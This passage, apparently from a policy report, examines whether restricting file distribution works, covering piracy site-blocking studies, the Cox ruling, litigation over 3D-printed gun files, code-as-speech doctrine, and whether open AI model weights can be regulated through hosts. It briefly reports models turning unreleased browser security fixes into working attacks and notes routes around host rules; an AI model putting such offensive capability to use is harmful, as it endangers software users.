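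The publicity also reached people who had never used kino.to. Those who read news articles about the closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 per cent, though the figure is uncertain because only 100 people in the sample fell into this group. The articles plausibly encouraged piracy, since many named alternative sites and some described watching a stream as free of legal risk. In France, by contrast, publicity had seemed to frighten people into paying.

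### Blocking one site, then fifty-three

A court that has no power over a foreign website can order internet providers in its own country to block access to it. The site and its files stay online, and customers can get around the block with a *virtual private network* (VPN), a service that makes their connection appear to come from another country.

British courts ordered such blocks in three waves, and Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied each of them in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. Everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group to use for comparison. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, reasoning that a block would matter more to daily visitors.

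| Wave | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012: The Pirate Bay | Fell 80–95% | Rose at other torrent sites | Rose | No lasting rise |
| November 2013: 19 sites | Fell 80–90% | Fell at cyberlockers, not at torrent sites | Rose | Rose about 8% |
| November 2014: 53 sites | Fell 88% | Fell | No clear change | Rose 7–12% |

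The percentages for paid streaming apply only to people who had used the blocked sites, and each wave's data stop after three months. The evidence is best for the 2014 wave, which has individual records for 24,620 people. For the earlier waves, the tracking company would release only averages for ten groups of users.

The researchers conclude that blocking works when it hits many sites at once. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but after losing twenty they have to search for a replacement, learn how to use it and risk malware, and a few pounds a month for Netflix may then seem easier. Viewers also want something new every week, so they face these obstacles repeatedly, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights never needs to return to the site.

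### Why the results differ

Danaher and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies conflict because some closures removed the files and others removed only links to them. Closing Megaupload destroyed the files, so every link to them stopped working. Closing kino.to removed only links, which a new site could put up again within days. A Dutch block on The Pirate Bay, which also left the files in place, produced no lasting fall in piracy. Takedown notices for pirated e-books removed both files and search results, and raised sales of those titles by about 15 per cent.

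The explanation fits, but the legal alternatives also differed from case to case. Europeans could not subscribe to a flat-rate service like Netflix when kino.to closed in 2011. The Megaupload study covered only countries where the studios already sold films online. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, four months before the block on The Pirate Bay, and had far more customers there by the time of the later waves. Because the number of blocked sites and the appeal of the legal alternative both rose between 2012 and 2014, comparing the three waves can't fully separate their effects.

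Results also depend on what a study measures. People who stopped pirating would most likely show up in iTunes track sales and visits to Netflix. McKenzie (2017) instead looked at cinema takings under warning systems in six countries and found no increase.

Most of the favourable results on films come from researchers connected with a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the arrangement guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*). The same group also published the failure of the 2012 block, which counts in its favour.

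### Did cheap legal services do more?

Techdirt's *Yet Another Study Shows You Beat Piracy Through Innovation, Rather Than Enforcement* (2018) criticizes the focus on enforcement as "a huge waste of time, resources and money".

The broad history supports the critics. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, while the industry defeated Napster and Grokster in court and sued listeners. Revenue recovered once subscription streaming took off. By 2026 the American industry alone was worth $17.7 billion, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

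The removal of a legal source also provided a natural experiment. In December 2007 the television network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes after a dispute with Apple. Danaher and three colleagues found in 2010 that piracy of those programmes then rose by about 11 per cent relative to other networks' programmes. The law had not changed, but people had lost a convenient way to pay for the programmes.

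The British study estimates that the 2014 blocks brought legal services 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers, while Netflix alone gained 1.9 million in Britain between 2014 and 2015. Not all of those new Netflix customers were former pirates, so the comparison can't show how much piracy Netflix replaced, but it suggests that blocking played a minor part in the growth of legal viewing.

The blocks of 2013 and 2014 still led some people to switch from piracy to paid services, but this depended on those services being available. Legal services probably did more than enforcement to reduce piracy, although none of these studies compares the two directly. Enforcement seems to have worked best when it pushed people towards a legal service they already found tolerable.

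### What internet providers have to do

An internet provider knows which customer is using which connection, so copyright owners have tried to make providers police their customers. Cox Communications, a large American provider, received more than 160,000 notices linking its customers to alleged infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but record companies considered this inadequate and sued. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

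On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent. A copyright owner must show that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. It is not enough that the provider kept serving particular customers it knew were infringing. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have preserved other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

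The decision extends the reasoning of Grokster to companies that merely carry traffic. It also weakens providers' incentive to cut off repeat infringers. A 1998 statute protects providers from damages if, among other things, they have a policy of doing so, but a provider that faces little risk of liability has much less need of that protection.

Blocking orders avoid the problem because they don't require the provider to have done anything wrong. More than 25 countries had tried site blocking by 2016. The United States came close to adopting it in January 2012, but Congress shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act after Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went offline in protest. In that case, the public was alarmed about the restriction. In January 2025 Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed that bill, introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act, which would let courts order large providers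 to block foreign piracy sites. A group of senators introduced a similar bill, the Block BEARD Act, that July.

Italy requires the fastest blocking. Since February 2024, its Piracy Shield system, built mainly to stop illegal broadcasts of live football, has required internet providers to block an address within 30 minutes of a report. In October 2024, the system cut Italian users off from Google Drive for several hours because a rights holder had reported one of Google's addresses and nobody caught the mistake in time.

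## Can the law stop people sharing files for printing guns?

Record companies could sue file sharers because the companies owned the songs. People who put gun designs online have usually drawn the designs themselves or have the designer's permission, so a government that wants to stop them has to forbid publication. In the United States, the publisher can invoke the First Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Defense Distributed, a Texas company, has been in and out of court over such bans since 2015. Its latest case could also affect AI, because the outcome depends on whether a file that tells a machine what to do counts as speech.

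### The Liberator files

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to make the state's ability to regulate firearms "technologically irrelevant", according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*. In May 2013 the company published plans for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol that anyone could make with a 3D printer, which builds objects in thin layers from a digital model. The gun had no serial number, so police could not trace it. Days later the State Department ordered the company to take the files down. The department claimed that they were "technical data" about weapons and that posting them online could amount to exporting them without a licence. It had once treated encryption software in much the same way. Wilson complied, but by then people had downloaded the plans about 100,000 times, and copies were on The Pirate Bay.

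Defense Distributed sued the State Department in May 2015, as Reason's *Can a Court Arbitrarily Conclude That 'Security' Overrules the First Amendment?* recounts. It asked the courts to suspend the ban during the case, and they refused. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reasoned in 2016 that a wrongful ban would harm the company only until the case ended, but files published in the meantime would stay online even if the government won. The court thus treated the impossibility of recalling a file as a reason to restrict it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that backed the company, objected that the courts had weighed the interests wrongly. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

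That June the State Department settled, agreeing to let the company publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Washington and several other states sued at the end of July, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement on 31 July, the day before the company had planned to reopen its online library in full. The company argued that publishing gun blueprints was no different from speaking on a street corner or publishing a book, Fortune (2019) reported. In November 2019 the judge ruled that the department had not properly justified its change of position. He ruled on administrative procedure and did not decide whether the files were speech.

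In 2020 the government moved most firearms from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, as it had done with encryption in the 1990s, but this time it kept a licence requirement for posting ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. The states won another injunction, but an appeals court lifted it in April 2021. Federal export law therefore still restricts posting the files openly but does not stop Americans from passing them to one another.

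### New Jersey makes sharing a crime

New Jersey wanted to stop Americans too. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue unless Defense Distributed stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. The company took them off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law covers gifts and loans as well as sales, and applies when the recipient is in New Jersey and has no manufacturer's licence or registration. Offenders usually face five to ten years in prison.

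The company went back online in 2020 with a screening system that refuses to send files to people outside the United States and to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. In that sense the law bound the publisher it was aimed at. But the screening did nothing about copies people had already downloaded. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says the company's earlier releases had led to millions of downloads.

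A state law is also hard to enforce against designers who live abroad and use false names. In 2020 a man in Germany who called himself JStark1809 released plans for a semi-automatic carbine intended for countries where gun parts are hard to buy. German police identified him the following year, after the design had spread to other countries.

### When code counts as speech

American courts distinguish between *coverage* and *protection*. They first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, the government must justify restricting that activity, and how strong the justification must be depends on the law. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the government must show that its law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. *Strict scrutiny* is much harder to satisfy.

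Around the turn of the century, three appeals courts considered whether the First Amendment protects computer code. In *Bernstein* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the mathematician fighting the encryption controls that it covered his source code. They noted that cryptographers used such code to state hypotheses precisely and to review one another's work. The majority offered no opinion on *object code*, the machine-language version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge called source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding.

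The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger* (2000), a law professor's challenge to the same controls. It held that the First Amendment protects source code generally because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They sent the case back for the lower court to decide, under intermediate scrutiny, whether the controls were lawful.

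A court can treat code as speech and still make its publisher take it down, as the Second Circuit did in *Corley* (2001). The case involved a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The court said that instructions to a computer are never speech, communication with an ordinary user may be, and code that another programmer can read generally is, even if it is object code. Eric Corley, who had posted the program, still lost, because the court found that the ban was aimed at what the program did to DVDs rather than at anything it told programmers.

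### What the Third Circuit decided

Defense Distributed's challenge to New Jersey's law spent years bouncing between courts in Texas and New Jersey before the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled on 12 February 2026. The opinion, reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), accepts that the First Amendment can cover code but holds that judges cannot assume it does. Anyone claiming coverage must show that the particular use of code that the law burdens involves communicating ideas. Code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, gets no coverage. The court told judges to consider:

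1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

Judge Cheryl Krause, who wrote the opinion, rejected the comparison with music. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make something happen that expresses nothing. She also borrowed a legal scholar's example that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it may be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank.

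The company lost because its complaint lacked necessary details. It listed many kinds of file, including some that New Jersey's statute plainly didn't ban, such as text files about gun laws, but didn't explain which ones were illegal to share. It also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but didn't say what any of them expressed. The trial judge offered the company a chance to add the missing details, and it declined. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case.

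The court also rejected the company's claim that the law was too vague. The plaintiffs had no standing to argue that the law violated their right to make guns, because they had not alleged that it had stopped any of them from printing one.

The court did not decide whether printable-gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's ban would survive if the First Amendment did cover them. It acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source and object code. Both sides described the ruling fairly. New Jersey's acting attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, celebrated it as a rejection of the company's challenge, Courthouse News reported, while Wilson called it "a purposeful evasion of the question".

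The full Third Circuit declined to rehear the case in April, and Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take it on 10 August. It argues that the ruling conflicts with *Junger* and is already influencing other courts, since a federal court in Florida adopted the five-part inquiry within about two weeks. New Jersey initially waived its right to respond. The justices asked for a response anyway, which suggests that at least one of them thought the petition deserved a closer look, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to hear the case. The petition also asks whether New Jersey's courts should have returned the case to Texas, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code.

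### Would model weights count as speech?

No appeals court has applied these cases to AI weights. On the Third Circuit's list, weights seem to have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. They are billions of numbers that no programmer can read as an argument or a set of instructions, and most people who download them want a working model. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues on similar grounds that weights function mainly as machine-readable instructions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

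But a file can be unreadable and still carry speech. Nobody can read a music file by looking at its numbers, yet a ban on distributing a protest song would restrict speech. The better distinction may be that a music file reproduces something a person chose to express, whereas a language model produces answers that its developer has never seen and might reject. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes this point about outputs, noting that ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle when everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The article still allows that weights may have some First Amendment dimension.

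Another article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security, takes the opposing view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) makes the related argument that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a developer exercises editorial control when it selects training data and sets guardrails. His argument is about outputs and design choices, so it doesn't directly establish a right to publish weights, but it would help American users of a foreign model. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to read foreign material do.

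The Third Circuit's inquiry depends on how code is used, so a researcher who publishes weights to let others examine how a model works would have a better claim than a company that publishes them to win customers. Defense Distributed lost after refusing to describe what its files expressed. An AI developer with good lawyers would probably avoid that mistake by attaching research papers and statements from scientists to its complaint.

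Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. This seems prudent, because a requirement to get permission before publishing is a *prior restraint*, which courts treat with particular suspicion. The Supreme Court set out the usual safeguards in a 1965 film-censorship case, *Freedman v. Maryland*. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and must go to court to enforce a refusal and bear the burden of proof there. The court must then rule promptly. The *Bernstein* majority objected to the encryption licences partly because they lacked these safeguards.

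These safeguards would still let a government briefly delay a release while it examined a model. They would make it harder to issue an open-ended order based on secret evidence, which frightened officials may want to do. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

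### From the file to the printer

Legislators have meanwhile turned to regulating 3D printers, which are a more promising target than files because they are physical goods that companies make and shops sell. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York, and police say he probably used a 3D-printed gun. In May 2026 New York enacted the first American law requiring new printers to block the printing of gun parts, as David Lieb of the Associated Press (2026) reports.

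Under the law, software will compare each submitted design with a database of known gun parts, and the printer will refuse the job if the match is close enough. One method would measure a design's shape, dimensions and other structural features. A technical account manager at Physna, a company that develops such technology, told Lieb that geometric searching was mature and ready to use. An expert panel must first recommend standards. The requirement is due to begin in 2029, but the date can slip if the panel finds the technology isn't yet feasible.

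New York is still trying to restrict the files. The same legislation makes it a felony to distribute or sell gun-printing code without gunsmith and federal firearms licences, according to Farrar in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

The main technical objection is that gun parts look like other things. Many colour photocopiers block the copying of banknotes, but they do so by detecting a pattern printed on the notes. A gun barrel resembles a pipe, and an S-shaped wall hanger may resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. A filter strict enough to catch slightly redesigned gun parts would also block harmless objects.

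Even a very accurate filter could block mostly harmless print jobs, because gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print. Suppose that 100 of every million print jobs are gun parts, and that the filter catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of everything else. It would block 99 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects, so about 99 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. The real rates are unknown. A panel could demand fewer false alarms, but the filter would then probably miss more gun parts.

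Users might also have to send their designs to a remote server for checking, which would expose private or commercially valuable work. Farrar reports a further worry that governments or companies could later use the same system to block spare parts or protest symbols. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, supports the legislation but told Lieb "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. By his figures, the world has more than 3 million 3D printers, up from about 30,000 in 2012, and some cost only a few hundred dollars.

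California passed a weaker version. The state Senate approved the amended bill, AB 2047, by 30 votes to 10, and the Assembly gave final approval by 60 to 18 on 4 September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that month as part of a package of ten gun bills. Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, writes that the amendments avoided the technical problems by creating a waiting period until 1 July 2027. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, writes that existing printers are exempt and that the main requirement cannot take effect until ASTM, a private organisation that writes technical standards, has acted.

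Farrar nevertheless expects the two states to influence printers sold elsewhere, because manufacturers may prefer to make one version for the whole country. American software companies faced a similar choice when export rules limited their encryption. If manufacturers adopt the filters everywhere, people who buy a printer for other reasons and later think of making a gun will face an extra obstacle, though someone who plans ahead can keep an old printer.

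### What the crime figures show

In 2017 American police sent federal authorities reports of about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes, and in 2023 they reported nearly 27,500, according to a US Department of Justice report that Lieb cites. These "ghost guns" include both printed guns and guns assembled from kits of factory-made parts. The department said criminals were increasingly using printed guns but did not say how many of the 27,500 were printed. Part of the rise may be due to police getting better at recognising and reporting homemade guns.

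Few sources count printed guns separately. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for tighter gun laws, gathered figures from about twenty American police departments and reported in 2025 that the number of printed guns they recovered had risen from roughly 30 in 2020 to more than 300 in 2024. These figures cannot give a national total, because the departments are not a random sample of the country and officers may not have recorded every printed part in guns that also had metal parts.

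In California, by contrast, the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 17 per cent in 2025, to 37 per cent below its 2021 level, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The printer law can't have caused this, since Newsom signed it afterwards. Restrictions on kits are a more plausible cause. In 2022 federal regulators required many kits to carry serial numbers and made sellers follow the same rules as for finished guns, and the Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 2025. But firearm homicides in California also fell by 19 per cent in 2025, so some of the decline in ghost guns may reflect a decline in gun crime.

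We can't tell from these figures whether New Jersey's ban on sharing files has reduced the number of printed guns. A fair test would compare printed-gun recoveries in New Jersey and similar states before and after November 2018, but few police forces were recording printed guns separately at the time. There is better evidence of the ban's effect on supply. It made a well-known publisher turn away New Jersey customers, but they could still get copies of the files from someone else.

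## Is frontier AI served from data centres or distributed as files?

The strongest AI models need far more memory than a home computer has, so someone who downloads one usually cannot run it. Most people who want to use one therefore go to a company with a data centre, and a government that cannot recall the file may still be able to give that company orders. By contrast, someone who downloads a gun design can make the gun on a printer that costs a few hundred dollars.

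### Hosted, downloadable and unreleased models

The strongest model available to the public in early December 2026 was hosted. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon also rank near the top, and all three are hosted.

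Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was the best American one, with 323. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models but reserve their most capable systems for their own services, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The ranking depends partly on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index when it appeared in October. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

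Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The gap for Kimi K3 in July was ten days. Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. During these gaps, an order to the developer could still have kept the weights private, but only the Chinese government had direct power over each developer.

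Companies release some models to selected customers first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could break into software without human help, only to organisations that defend computer systems. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone else on 13 October. Companies may also keep some models entirely private. Raschka warns that they may have reached the published scores earlier with such models, so comparisons of public models can understate their lead.

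### Copying Kimi K3 and running it

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) in a 4-bit format. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the basic arithmetic is:

- **Size:** 2.8 × 10¹² weights × 4 bits = 1.12 × 10¹³ bits, or 1.4 terabytes.
- **Download:** 1.12 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours on a one-gigabit connection.
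- **Memory:** 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 17.5, so 18 chips.

The published files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A 4-bit format needs extra numbers to set the scale of each small block of weights, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. At that size, the download takes about three and a half hours and the weights fill 20 chips. A pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive can still hold the model.

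Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights at a time. Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most of K3's layers contain 896 small networks called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. It may select different experts for the next token, so the computer has to keep all of them readily accessible.

The model also needs working memory for the text in progress. In a July post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user reported running K3 on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes per chip, and the user set aside about 8 more for text in progress. That was enough for roughly 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the million that K3 can handle in one conversation.

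The two servers produced 16.8 tokens a second for one person. With 54 requests at once, they produced 147 tokens a second in total, fewer than three per request. Newer chips are faster. vLLM is a program that runs models on servers. Its set-up guide, *Kimi-K3* (2026), recommends at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and several machines for commercial traffic. Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 accelerators (AI chips), according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*.

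A user who can accept slow output needs less hardware. Featherless, a hosting company, describes running K3 from a server's ordinary memory, without AI chips. The server must read about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token, and its memory can supply about 576 gigabytes a second, which limits it to 11 tokens a second. Featherless expects the real speed to be well below that, acceptable for overnight jobs but too slow for an *agent*, a model that works through a long task by itself. Featherless sells hosting as an alternative to this setup, but its arithmetic is sound. At the maximum speed, the server would produce about 317,000 tokens in an eight-hour night. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows models 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated cyberattack. The server would need more than three months to write that many, although much of the total is probably text that the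 model reads, which goes faster.

Renting access is much easier. On the day the weights came out, seven companies offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Most charged $15 per million tokens of output, so a 1,000-token answer cost about one and a half cents, plus a smaller charge for the question.

Moonshot needed outside hosts as well. Three days after it unveiled K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights "unlocks" the capacity that other companies have already built. Moonshot uses the K3 licence to try to keep some control over those companies. If a business sells access to models, and it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before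 using K3 commercially. Moonshot evidently thinks large hosts are few and visible enough to be worth pursuing, and a regulator would need the same to be true.

### How much people use open models

Most traffic on OpenRouter now goes to open-weight models. In July 2026 the top five models there by weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts the open-weight share at 69.1 per cent of the tokens he could classify. The share was about a third in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report.

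Every token in these figures went through OpenRouter to a host that ran the model, so a rule on hosts could cover this traffic even though the weights are public.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Its data leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who chat on those companies' own websites, though its *State of AI* calls the data a representative cross-section of how people use language models. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone in October 2025. Tunguz accepts that open models are still a fraction of all inference.

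Each common measure of use has a different unit.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens | Text going to and from models through OpenRouter | Direct sales, chat services and private machines |
| Hugging Face downloads | Each time a person or program fetches a model's files | How much anyone then uses the model |
| Company surveys | Firms that say they use a model | How heavily they use it, unless the survey asks |
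| Chat-service users | People who use a service in a given week or month | How much each person uses it, and use by other companies' software |

A company that uses a cheap open model to summarise a million documents may generate more tokens than thousands of people chatting, yet it counts as one firm in a survey and adds no users to a chat service's total. If it runs the model through a hosting provider, it may not download the model at all. Conversely, an automated system that fetches the same files every night adds 30 downloads a month without adding a user.

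Price explains much of the remaining difference. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) points out that token counts understate the position of premium suppliers, whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. If every closed model cost ten times as much as every open one, the open models' 69.1 per cent of tokens in Tunguz's figures would be only 18 per cent of spending, or 7 per cent at thirty times the price. Actual price differences vary, and K3.1 Pro costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

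Businesses seem to be choosing open models mainly for work that doesn't need the best model. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation. A company that wants to save money has little reason to buy 16 expensive chips that would sit idle for much of the day, so much of this work will probably stay with hosts.

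None of the four measures counts answers that people generate on their own machines. A rule on hosts would not cover this use, and nobody has a good estimate of how common it is.

### How far open models lag

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. After a release, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model and was 93 days behind.

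Other general estimates of the lag are a little longer. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, based on an index that combines results from many tests.

The gap was wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch's results on a version of the index devoted to that field. In October the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so Epoch's researchers put the lag at six to seven months. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some scores come from only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

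AISI ran its own tests in July for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer such simulations, and they lack the active defenders a real company might have.

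AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December it reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulations, and that the gap had broadly held. Both open and closed models had become much more capable.

The estimated lag of open models can depend more on which tests are used than on which models are compared. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train models to do well on public questions, either deliberately or by accident when the questions end up in the training data. Estimates of two or three months may therefore be too low.

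The lag also varies by skill, which a single figure can't show. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 slightly beat Claude Fable 5 at difficult web searches, scoring 91.2 to 88.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools, almost ten points lower than Fable 5. A government worried about one dangerous skill needs to know the lag for that skill, and the general index may be a poor substitute.

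### Frontier performance on a home computer

Even the largest graphics cards for home computers have about 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3 would take 49 of them. Ollama, an application people normally use to run models on their own machines, offers K3 only through the cloud, according to iGeeksBlog.

Frontier performance later reaches home computers through smaller models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Developers achieve this by improving training methods and distilling larger models.

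*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, one of which has 36 billion weights and would take up 18 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It uses only 4 billion of those weights for each token, so the computer reads about 2 gigabytes each time, a twenty-sixth of what K3 needs. On some tests of programming and other practical tasks, it matched or beat models many times its size, but it trailed OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna on long documents and factual accuracy.

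Small models have less room to store facts, so these weaknesses may persist even as their reasoning improves, though a search engine can supply some of the missing facts. Epoch's estimate of a one-year lag is also more than a year old, and it describes performance on particular tests. It is better evidence that home models will soon reach the reasoning scores of earlier frontier models than that they will match a frontier model at everything.

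### What a rule on hosts would reach

A rule on hosts would affect people who use chat services and businesses that buy access to models, whether the weights are secret or public. These users probably account for most current use of the strongest models. The rule would also cover most long, fast-moving work by agents, because few people own machines that can run a model like K3 at a useful speed.

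Customers who rent bare machines from a cloud company and load the weights themselves would be harder to regulate. The cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they rent, but it may not know which model they are running. A rule that covered only companies selling access to models would miss these customers.

Universities, companies and governments that own suitable servers could keep running models without a host, as could people who run smaller models at home. Others could switch to a host abroad. The United States has an advantage because it has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10 per cent for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But a small share of the world's chips can still serve many customers.

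Dangerous use can also take little computing. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. A criminal group could afford to do this on rented machines, or perhaps on its own hardware. A rule that covered nearly all tokens could therefore still miss some of the use that worries officials most.

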